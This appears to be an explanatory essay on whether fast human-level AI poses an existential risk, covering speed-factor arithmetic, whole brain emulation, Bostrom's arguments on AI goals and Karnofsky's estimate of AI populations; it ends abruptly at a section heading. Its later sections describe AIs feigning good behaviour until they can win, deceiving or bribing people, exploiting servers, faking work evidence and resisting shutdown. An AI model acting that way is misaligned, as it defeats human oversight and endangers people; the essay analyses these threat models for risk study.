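# Fast human-level AI as an existential risk, and the uncertain date of whole brain emulation

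## The claim, its terms and its two parts

Fast human-level AI is a computer system that thinks about as well as a capable person, but many times faster. Some writers on AI regard such a system as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. They claim that it could overpower people without being cleverer than them, because its speed would give it far more time to think. A mind that works 100 times as fast as a human brain can do a century's worth of thinking in a year.

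"Human-level AI" here means a computer system that can do about the full range of intellectual work a capable human can, whatever its speed. Holden Karnofsky uses a similar working definition in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, where he describes a system without a human body that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. A system's speed factor is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking it does in one hour of ordinary time. Subjective time is ordinary time multiplied by the speed factor, so a system with a speed factor of 100 has 2,400 subjective hours in a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that can do all a human intellect can, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". The name can mislead, since the definition doesn't require the system to have better ideas than a person could have had with enough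 time.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a mind that gets faster, with no other relevant change, does not thereby get more intelligent. This sets the argument apart from the better-known "intelligence explosion" of the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AIs design the processors they run on, and processor speed doubles with every two subjective years of their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Physics rules that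 out, as Chalmers says, but may allow speeds far above the human pace. The claim about fast human-level AI needs neither explosion, because a large speed factor would be enough even if it never rose again.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. Human-level thinking can run on a computer.
2. A computer can run it much faster than a brain does.
3. Speed, alone or together with copying, gives such a system decisive power, enough to prevail even if people try to stop it.
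4. The system's aims conflict with human survival.
5. Therefore an existential catastrophe is possible.

The argument has two parts. Premise 2 and some of premise 3 are about speed, and the rest would be the same if every machine thought at a human pace.

Arguments for premise 2 usually start from hardware. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short statement that predates his book of the same title, put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one. That figure compares components. The speed factor of a whole mind could be much lower, because a computer may need a great many operations to do what one neuron does. The comparison is still in use. The Spectator, describing the 2025 book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors with synapses and gets a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which is a speed factor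 of 12,000. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a far lower number in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines millions of copies of a system that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. His systems are also smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, so speed is not their only advantage.

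Premise 3 mixes speed with copying, which are different advantages. A thousand copies at an ordinary pace do a thousand days of thinking in a day, but none of them finishes a long chain of reasoning any sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The gap narrows when the work splits into independent pieces. Karnofsky's version of the argument in Cold Takes relies on the number of copies and hardly on speed.

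Premise 4 has nothing to do with speed, since a fast system with harmless aims satisfies premises 1 to 3 but threatens nobody in this way. Karnofsky deliberately asks first whether AIs could defeat humanity and leaves for later whether they would try. Amodei makes the same distinction. He thinks his imagined population of AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. He rejects the view that first principles show a conflict of aims to be inevitable, or even probable, but considers it a real risk.

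The conclusion is only that catastrophe is possible. All the premises must be true of the same system for it to happen by this route, so its probability by this route cannot be higher than that of the least probable premise.

### Brains, emulations and simulations

Much of the writing on fast minds uses a copied human brain as its example, so some basic biology helps. Neurons are cells that signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A synapse is a junction where one neuron affects another, most often by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses and connections change with activity, and learning and memory depend on this plasticity. A connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which in a nervous system. Like a wiring diagram, it leaves out a good deal about how the parts behave.

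A whole brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causes and effects, neuron by neuron, at a chosen level of detail. The standard early account is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the work into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scans to build a software model, and running that very large model on a computer.

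Sandberg and Bostrom also say that a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal process that produces them. They define both terms formally in a footnote. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

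No model of a brain could pass this test if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then diverge from the original, but only into behaviour that the original might equally well have shown.

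A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, counts as a simulation rather than an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They differ because a diary holds much less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different internal processes could have produced the same pages. More text would narrow the range of possible processes, but the model would still be learning to match the text.

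A language model could still be human-level AI, because human-level AI is defined by what a system can do and not, like emulation, by how it does it. A system could therefore satisfy premise 1 without resembling a brain in any interesting way.

Whether a brain model counts as an emulation is partly a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on criteria such as the accuracy of their connections, the variety of their cell types, their plasticity and their time resolution. They also set a minimum that a model must meet to be a candidate, though meeting it does not show that the model is faithful to the animal. They reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

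### What emulation does for the argument

Emulation has two uses here, which are easy to confuse. The first is as evidence for premise 1. If a brain is a physical process, and that process produces human-level thinking, then a close enough copy should too. Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of law-governed parts, that we will have the capacity to emulate this machine, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. The argument is attractive because it requires so little knowledge of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and that we could have both without understanding how the parts produce a mind. They concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, at least to decide which data to collect and to test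 the result.

The other use is as an illustration. Bostrom's 2014 book, in a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes, presents an emulation on fast hardware as the simplest example of speed superintelligence. Its main case is an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. The example is simple because only the speed changes. The system is by hypothesis a working copy of a person, so there is no need to argue about whether it can do what people do. Chalmers gives a further reason, though for a different purpose. Past a certain point, a better emulation of a brain is more accurate but no cleverer, so emulation on its own gives speed without added intelligence.

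Whole brain emulation can serve as an illustration even if nobody ever achieves it. The evidence for premise 1 also does not depend wholly on emulation. Chalmers offers a separate argument from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. He also lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as other routes, though he thinks direct programming is unlikely to succeed. If emulation turned out to be impossible, premise 1 would lose one of its supports but could still be true.

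### Possible in principle, and when

The in-principle case rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealised general-purpose computer, and the thesis is that it can compute any function that a physical process can compute. If what a brain does is such a function, a computer can do it too. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this does not show that the computation is feasible. A calculation that an ideal machine could do with unlimited time and memory may be beyond any machine that people could build.

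Sandberg and Bostrom list the other assumptions that whole brain emulation depends on. Brain activity must be computable, or its uncomputable aspects must make no difference to behaviour. The brain's components must be understandable well enough to model, and a practical computer must be able to run the model. Emulating the brain and some parts of the body must be enough, without the whole body. The most important assumption is probably scale separation, the idea that at some level of detail, events at finer scales no longer matter individually. Computers have this property, which is why software can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids don't have it, so predicting the large swirls requires following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

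The level of detail an emulation would need is unsettled. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract modules down to quantum interactions, and the computing power required rises steeply as the detail gets finer. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose a middle level, somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell. Two thought that a coarser model might do, and two that an emulator might have to represent complexes of proteins, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence, because the group was small and had an interest in the project. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another guide to Bostrom's book, reports the physicist Richard Jones's argument that an emulation would have to go down to molecules and that the project is therefore infeasible. Seventeen years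 after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary details as an open, empirical question. Their candidates include particular proteins, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits.

Other doubts are philosophical. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human minds surpass any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be a conventional computer, so if the brain uses some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses it too. This reply supports the possibility of artificial minds in general, but it gives less support to premise 1 as stated above, which is about computers, and it leaves open how fast such a device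 could run.

John Searle and Ned Block made a different objection, that even a successful emulation might have no mind or real intelligence. This matters less for the risk argument, because Chalmers defines intelligence here by behaviour, and a system that plans and acts like a person has the same effects on the world whether or not it is conscious. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

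None of this sets a date for emulation. Chalmers's version of the emulation argument includes the words "before long", by which he means within centuries, but the case that emulation is possible doesn't depend on them. Bostrom held both parts of this position in 2009. He thought that approaches modelled on biology were more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart, piece by piece, the one system already known to have general intelligence. He also thought that human-level AI might be a couple of decades, many decades or centuries away, and that a less brain-like method might well get there sooner. If one does, the date of emulation will have little effect on when the risk begins.

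## Bostrom's brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain

*On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces two short paragraphs from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that describe a fast emulation. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He then asks the reader to imagine having a mind 10,000 times faster when a friend drops a teacup. The cup would seem to sink towards the carpet over several hours, leaving time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

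Most of these figures are about right. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would read a ten-hour book in 3.6 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it 40,000 subjective hours, or about 4.6 years, which is a realistic length for a doctorate. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour day would give it a little over 900 years. These totals include nights, and a faithful copy of a person would presumably still need sleep, so not all of that time would go into work.

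Bostrom's figure for how long the teacup seems to fall is too high. A cup dropped from 80 centimetres lands in about 0.4 seconds, which is 4,000 subjective seconds, or a little over an hour. It would have to drop from nearly six metres to fall for three subjective hours. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this figure. But if the shop's web page took half a second to load, the emulation would wait 83 subjective minutes for it and could not order a replacement cup before the first one landed.

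Distance is also a problem. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, Sandberg (2018) points out that communication has little room to improve because it already runs at or near the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of that speed, so a message takes roughly 95 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth. That is 16 subjective minutes for a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain, and more than a day for one running a million times faster. Bostrom recognises that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he suggests that such a mind might cope in part by being very tiny or living in a virtual world.

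### From neurons to a speed factor

In the teacup passage Bostrom assumes a speed factor of 10,000. The hardware comparison behind such numbers comes from another part of the book, which the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom writes that neurons work at a peak rate of about 200 cycles a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion, which is ten million times faster. He also compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, whereas parts of a computer can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times the top speed of nerve fibres.

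Like his million-fold figure from 2009, these ratios compare components and not whole minds. A thought is a chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose a brain needs N_b steps in a row and does f_b of them a second, while a computer needs N_c steps in a row for the same thought and does f_c of them a second. The speed factor is then

S = (f_c / f_b) × (N_b / N_c)

Bostrom's hardware comparison gives only the first fraction. The second would be 1 if the processor could complete a neural step in a single tick, which nobody expects. If each neural step takes k ticks in a row, S is ten million divided by k. S is 10,000, Bostrom's figure, if k is 1,000, and 100 if k is 100,000. If k is ten million, the computer is no faster than the brain.

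Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the first of these values in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They begin with a deliberately naive brain model that runs at the speed of its transistors. Every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuitry works out which neurons fire next. They concede that this device probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and timing, and that it couldn't learn, because its rules are built into the wiring. To allow for this, they suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change a thousand times in a row for every spike. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while Yudkowsky and Soares put even the fastest neurons at only about a hundred spikes a second. On these assumptions, a mind running on 2025 hardware would still be 10,000 times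 as fast as a human one.

The thousand steps cover only the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether a neuron spikes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors that computation takes. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in a row, since biology tends to do things in parallel, but this is an informed guess. They offer the whole calculation as a point about what physics permits, not as a prediction about simulating neurons in chemical detail. The calculation also assumes purpose-built circuitry. A general-purpose computer has to share its processors among many neurons, which can make an emulation far slower than these figures suggest.

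Bostrom has a better reason for thinking that the chains are short. He notes that at 200 cycles a second, anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, and may involve only a few dozen. Brains get so much done in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once. If each of a hundred steps took a thousand ticks, a 2 GHz processor would finish a one-second thought in 50 microseconds, 20,000 times as fast as the brain. This is double the estimate of 10,000 only because it assumes a hundred steps a second, which is half the peak rate.

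However many processors a calculation runs on, it can't finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps, which Sandberg calls the critical path. He gives the example of adding up a list of numbers. One processor needs about as many steps as there are numbers, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so a thousand numbers take about ten rounds. Other calculations, such as the paths of three bodies that attract one another, can't be split up like this, because each moment depends on the last.

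The number of serial steps an emulation needs is at least tied to the number the brain needs. For an AI of some other design, this number, N_c, could be anything. The AI might need fewer steps than a brain for arithmetic and far more for judging whether a stranger is lying, so its speed factor would differ from task to task. We can therefore infer fast thought from fast transistors only if we have an estimate of the serial steps required, and nobody has one for human-level thinking in general. Still, a computer could lose 99.99 per cent of a ten-million-fold speed advantage and think a thousand times as fast as a person.

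### People who look like statues

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the same comparison with slow-motion video. He had spent about twelve years trying to persuade people that AI could threaten human survival, and they kept asking for a specific story of how it would happen. When he gave one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a clip shot from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform barely move. He asks them to picture AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people for a year, which would be ten million subjective years for the AI systems, while humans stand around like plants or rocks.

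Critch says he has tried the argument on around thirty people, showing about half of them the video. Those who saw it seemed to spend much longer thinking up for themselves how things could go wrong, though this is one person's impression of a few conversations. The video also shows a much smaller speed difference than the one in Critch's argument. A reader worked out from the camera's frame rate (1,300 frames a second, played back at 50) that it slows the scene by a factor of 26. People already look like statues at that speed, and Critch's figure is almost 400,000 times larger.

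Several readers rejected the factor of ten million. Running a whole brain's worth of computation at that rate would produce heat that has to be removed, and one reader pointed out that much smaller systems, which pick out objects in video, struggle to handle 60 frames a second. The same reader thought a factor of 100 was entirely plausible, particularly for a system that could use 100 times the energy, and that the argument mostly still worked at that speed. That figure is easier to defend, and in the terms used above it allows 100,000 ticks per neural step, 100 times as many as Yudkowsky and Soares allow.

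The other main objection was that an AI that thinks faster does not necessarily act faster. If a military drone needs a human operator's permission to fire, letting an AI decide removes that delay, but the drone flies no faster. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, flying it 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy, and the drone was not designed for that. The objector wanted Critch to name at least one attack that a fast AI could carry out and people could not.

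One reader suggested persuasion. A mind running a thousand times as fast as its listeners could hold a thousand phone conversations at once and give each its full attention, checking facts and weighing every sentence while seeming to answer immediately. It could also hold a thousand remote jobs, set up companies with the money and hire people to do physical work. The objector accepted that this was a real advantage but thought that the path from there to the end of the world was still vague and depended on too many people going along with it. It is also hard to argue that speed is essential here, because a thousand copies running at ordinary speed could do nearly the same. The listeners still talk and make up their minds at a human pace, so a faster mind could reach more people but not win over any one of them much sooner.

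Another reader defended speed by reversing the comparison. If one side in a war, or in a contest between two firms, could act on only four days a year but had a very secure room for its discussions, the secrecy would hardly make up for the lost time. This fairly represents a speed factor of about 90, provided the fast side can use its extra days. If it spends most of them waiting for deliveries, laboratory results or other people's decisions, its advantage shrinks towards nothing.

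Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being strongly superior in only one or two respects may be enough, citing the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered much larger societies without having better brains. But in their account, the conquistadors' advantage lay in technology and strategy. A fast mind would first have to use its thinking time to develop a comparable advantage, and developing new technology usually requires experiments.

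### Speed as one form of superintelligence among three

In the same chapter as the teacup example, Bostrom describes two other ways for a system to be superintelligent, and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki has an entry on each. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) defines the first as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general areas, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or group. Adding members or organising them better improves such a system. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) defines the second as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee, for example, presumably could not do algebra even if it had a thousand years to think.

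Bostrom distinguishes between what each form is good at straight away, its direct reach, and what it could eventually achieve, its indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could be used to create the others. A fast emulation might spend a few subjective centuries designing a cleverer successor, and a large enough organisation of ordinary minds might find a way to build a fast mind. Speed is therefore a sufficient starting point in Bostrom's account but not a necessary one. If fast minds turned out to be impossible, he could still argue that machines could become powerful through numbers or quality.

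*Superintelligence 5* favours speed over numbers more strongly. A single fast system can do the parts of a job one after another without passing messages between workers, so it should be able to do anything that a comparable collective can. The guide considers one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a fast mind could take up different approaches at different times. This answer is less convincing for an emulation, because a copy of one person starts with one education and one set of habits, and more time does not automatically supply others.

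The value of extra research time also depends on why discoveries are hard to make. In the discussion below the guide, Phil Goetz estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, a rough figure based on lists of famous advances. He blamed organisation, since researchers can read and absorb only a small part of what their colleagues produce. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, said each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. If the problem is organisation, a fast mind doing the work of thousands would avoid much of it. But if the easy discoveries have gone, 10,000 subjective years of research will produce far less than 10,000 times the results of one year.

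The argument from speed holds up well against one common objection to the book. Brundage's largely favourable review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might limit machines and humans alike. In that case, computers might one day be as clever as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, but not enormously cleverer. Such a limit would rule out quality superintelligence of the kind Bostrom fears, but it would not prevent a mind of human quality from running 100 times as fast.

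Brundage also reports an objection from the economist Robin Hanson that applies to speed as much as to quality. Hanson sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world, because innovation is spread over many projects. If many rival groups had equally fast minds, none would have an advantage over the others, but all would be ahead of people without such minds.

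### Why a fast mind also needs a dangerous aim

These advantages do not by themselves amount to a catastrophe. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists three premises in Bostrom's argument for existential risk. One is that a superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. The other two, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, are about aims. Speed is not part of any of the three premises and is only one possible reason to believe the premise about power.

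Bostrom had already defended the two theses about aims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. An extremely capable machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

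Bostrom argues that even a highly intelligent mind might not work out what is right and then do it. He first cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire, but his thesis doesn't depend on Hume. A strong enough desire could outweigh whatever pull moral beliefs have, or a machine could be superb at planning and yet lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

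The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make every combination of intelligence and goals practically easy to build. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and he too begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Orthogonality therefore removes one reason for comfort, the belief that intelligence brings good aims with it, but it does not establish how likely a particular machine is to have bad ones. On that question, Bostrom relies partly on the engineering claim that a simple goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build in than a concern for human welfare.

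The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to explain why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand or calculating pi, might be dangerous. Some things usually help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers. People might switch it off, and they also use land, energy and materials that it could turn into computers. If it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it has a reason to do so, even if it hates no one. In this part of the argument, speed is something a machine might seek, since extra computing power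 would let it run faster.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that the case for acquiring resources without limit is strongest for an agent that has no serious rivals and has the technology to gather resources easily. An agent that has serious rivals, or lacks that technology, may do better to leave resources alone. A newly built mind that is fast but otherwise ordinary would probably start in this weaker position. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that cooperates only while it benefits would stop when its situation improved, and its earlier good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do next.

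The mind in Bostrom's teacup passage is very fast but does no harm. It watches a friend drop a teacup and orders a new one. If it ran a million times faster than a brain instead of 10,000 times, it could think longer before ordering the cup. But if its aims conflicted with people's, it could spend every extra subjective year planning against them before they had time to respond.

An emulation's aims seem easier to predict than those of other machines. Bostrom thinks that a high-fidelity emulation might inherit the motives of the person it copies, and perhaps keep them even after its intelligence is improved. If so, his simplest example of a fast mind is also among the least likely to want something as strange as endless digits of pi. But a copy of a ruthless person would also be ruthless, and Bostrom warns that the copying process, or the emulation's later operation, could corrupt its values.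 Speed could make this worse. No human character has lasted much more than a century, while an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain would have 10,000 subjective years in which to change during a single calendar year.

Fast systems can do damage without any conflict of aims. Sandberg describes how people lose control of a process when it changes faster than they can follow and correct it. In 2013, for example, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier. Sandberg gives this as an example of trading algorithms misreading the news in a market where stopping to check takes too long. A fast mind with good intentions could make similar mistakes, and they might spread before anyone noticed. But a jump in the oil price is far less serious than extinction. For such an error to become an existential catastrophe, the system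 would need control over something that can do irreversible harm before people can react.

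## Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs

Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AIs with about the abilities of a skilled professional could defeat humanity through their numbers, without being cleverer or faster than people. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, rivalling the world's in size and growing quickly, that tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population, and so should worry about an equally large number of AIs without bodies.

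### How many copies the training hardware could run

Karnofsky's argument starts from a difference in cost. Developers first train an AI system, an enormous calculation that fits the system to its data. Running the finished system takes far less computing power, so the computers that did the training can run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his costs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with biology. He assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Then

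10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to 317 million years of work, or 317 million copies running for one year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies also run day and night, while a person with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so the copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people.

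The answer rises in proportion to the training cost and falls in proportion to the running cost:

| Training cost (FLOP) | Running cost of one copy (FLOP/s) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |

Both inputs could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. He also assumes far less training compute than she does, which lowers it. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a comparison of such estimates, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who puts her median for training at about 10³⁵ FLOP. With both of her central figures, the same division gives about three trillion copies. Karnofsky therefore says that a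 later arrival would only strengthen his point.

An earlier arrival could weaken it a great deal. *Counting AGIs* extends a forecast by the research group Epoch AI and estimates that the largest possible training run will be about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and won't reach 10³⁰ until 2034. If a laboratory trained a human-level AI with 10²⁷ FLOP, and each copy still needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, the same amount of compute could run 317,000 copies for a year, about the population of a medium-sized city. The number would be higher if whatever reduced the compute needed for training also reduced the compute needed to run each copy.

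Running the copies would also require someone to pay for a second year of computing. A reader of the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a developer might spend 99 per cent of its budget on training and have almost nothing left for copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had succeeded, and that if they didn't, computing would soon be cheap enough for somebody else to afford both the training and the copies.

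### Fewer copies, thinking faster

Davidson, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate on the blog Planned Obsolescence, starting from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He assumes that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over four months, so the hardware does about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. GPT-4 takes about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, which is about three-quarters of a word. The training hardware could therefore produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 simultaneous tasks at ten tokens a second each. For the next model, Davidson assumes ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and ten times the data. Training then takes 100 times as much compute but each token takes only ten times as much, so the number of copies the training hardware can run increases tenfold with each generation.

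He then imagines a later model that is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. The company could run 10 million copies at human speed, he suggests, or 1 million at 10 times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times. The amount of thinking per hour is the same in each case, but the time it takes to finish a job can be very different. Suppose a job would take one person 10,000 hours, and 1,000 of those hours form a chain in which every step depends on the one before. With N copies at a speed factor of S, the job takes

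T = (1,000 + 9,000 / N) / S hours

Ten million copies at human speed need 1,000 hours, or six weeks, because extra copies can't speed up steps that must be done in sequence. A million copies at 10 times human speed need 100 hours, and 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed need ten. The 9,000 hours of work that can be divided among the copies take about three seconds in every case.

By this arithmetic, speed is always at least as good as numbers, but this ignores hardware. A language model works out each token from the tokens before it, so a single copy gets faster only if each token takes less time. If human speed is ten tokens a second, 100 times human speed is a token every millisecond. Adding a second copy on a second set of chips is easier than doubling the speed of the first, and Davidson claims only that trading copies for speed is potentially possible.

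The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for people. As with the thousand phone conversations, a fast copy would finish talking with someone who speaks at a human pace no sooner than an ordinary copy would, so this kind of work gains as much from more copies as from faster ones.

Some forecasts combine large numbers of copies with faster thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed.

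All these figures depend on how many tokens count as one person's thinking, which nobody knows. Davidson uses ten tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, uses 100 a minute in his own estimate, about a sixth as many. *Counting AGIs* tries several human rates and two assumptions about how much of GPT-4 is active at once, and its estimates of the GPT-4 population range from about 52,000 to 5.9 million.

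### From a large population to a defeated humanity

Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Bostrom's theses about AIs' aims are one attempt to explain such hostility.

The population would first have to grow. Karnofsky argues that AIs with the skills of well-paid scientists, programmers and traders could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions. He gives no growth rate and says the speed is hard to judge. There may be hardware to rent, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* found that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories. But *Counting AGIs* predicts that competitors and national security rules will keep much of it out of any one developer's reach.

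The AIs would also have to avoid being switched off. Karnofsky describes this part in the most detail, though he calls the whole account speculative. The AIs would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution do. Meanwhile they would acquire a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them, so that on paper it belonged to humans. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake evidence that they were working hard for the company. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack small countries now.

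Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger. If powerful computers were everywhere and few of them ran AIs, a single escaped system could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and multiply with little competition. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky says least about how the AIs would win. He lists engineered diseases, large numbers of military robots and control of other people's computers, and says that a large enough population could develop enough military power. This is plausible for a group that rivals humanity in size and skill, but he does not estimate how large the population would need to be or how long the preparations would take. He gives a mechanism that critics can examine for how the AIs would escape shutdown, but for their victory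 he relies mainly on the intuition behind his comparison with another planet.

### The cost of human-level work

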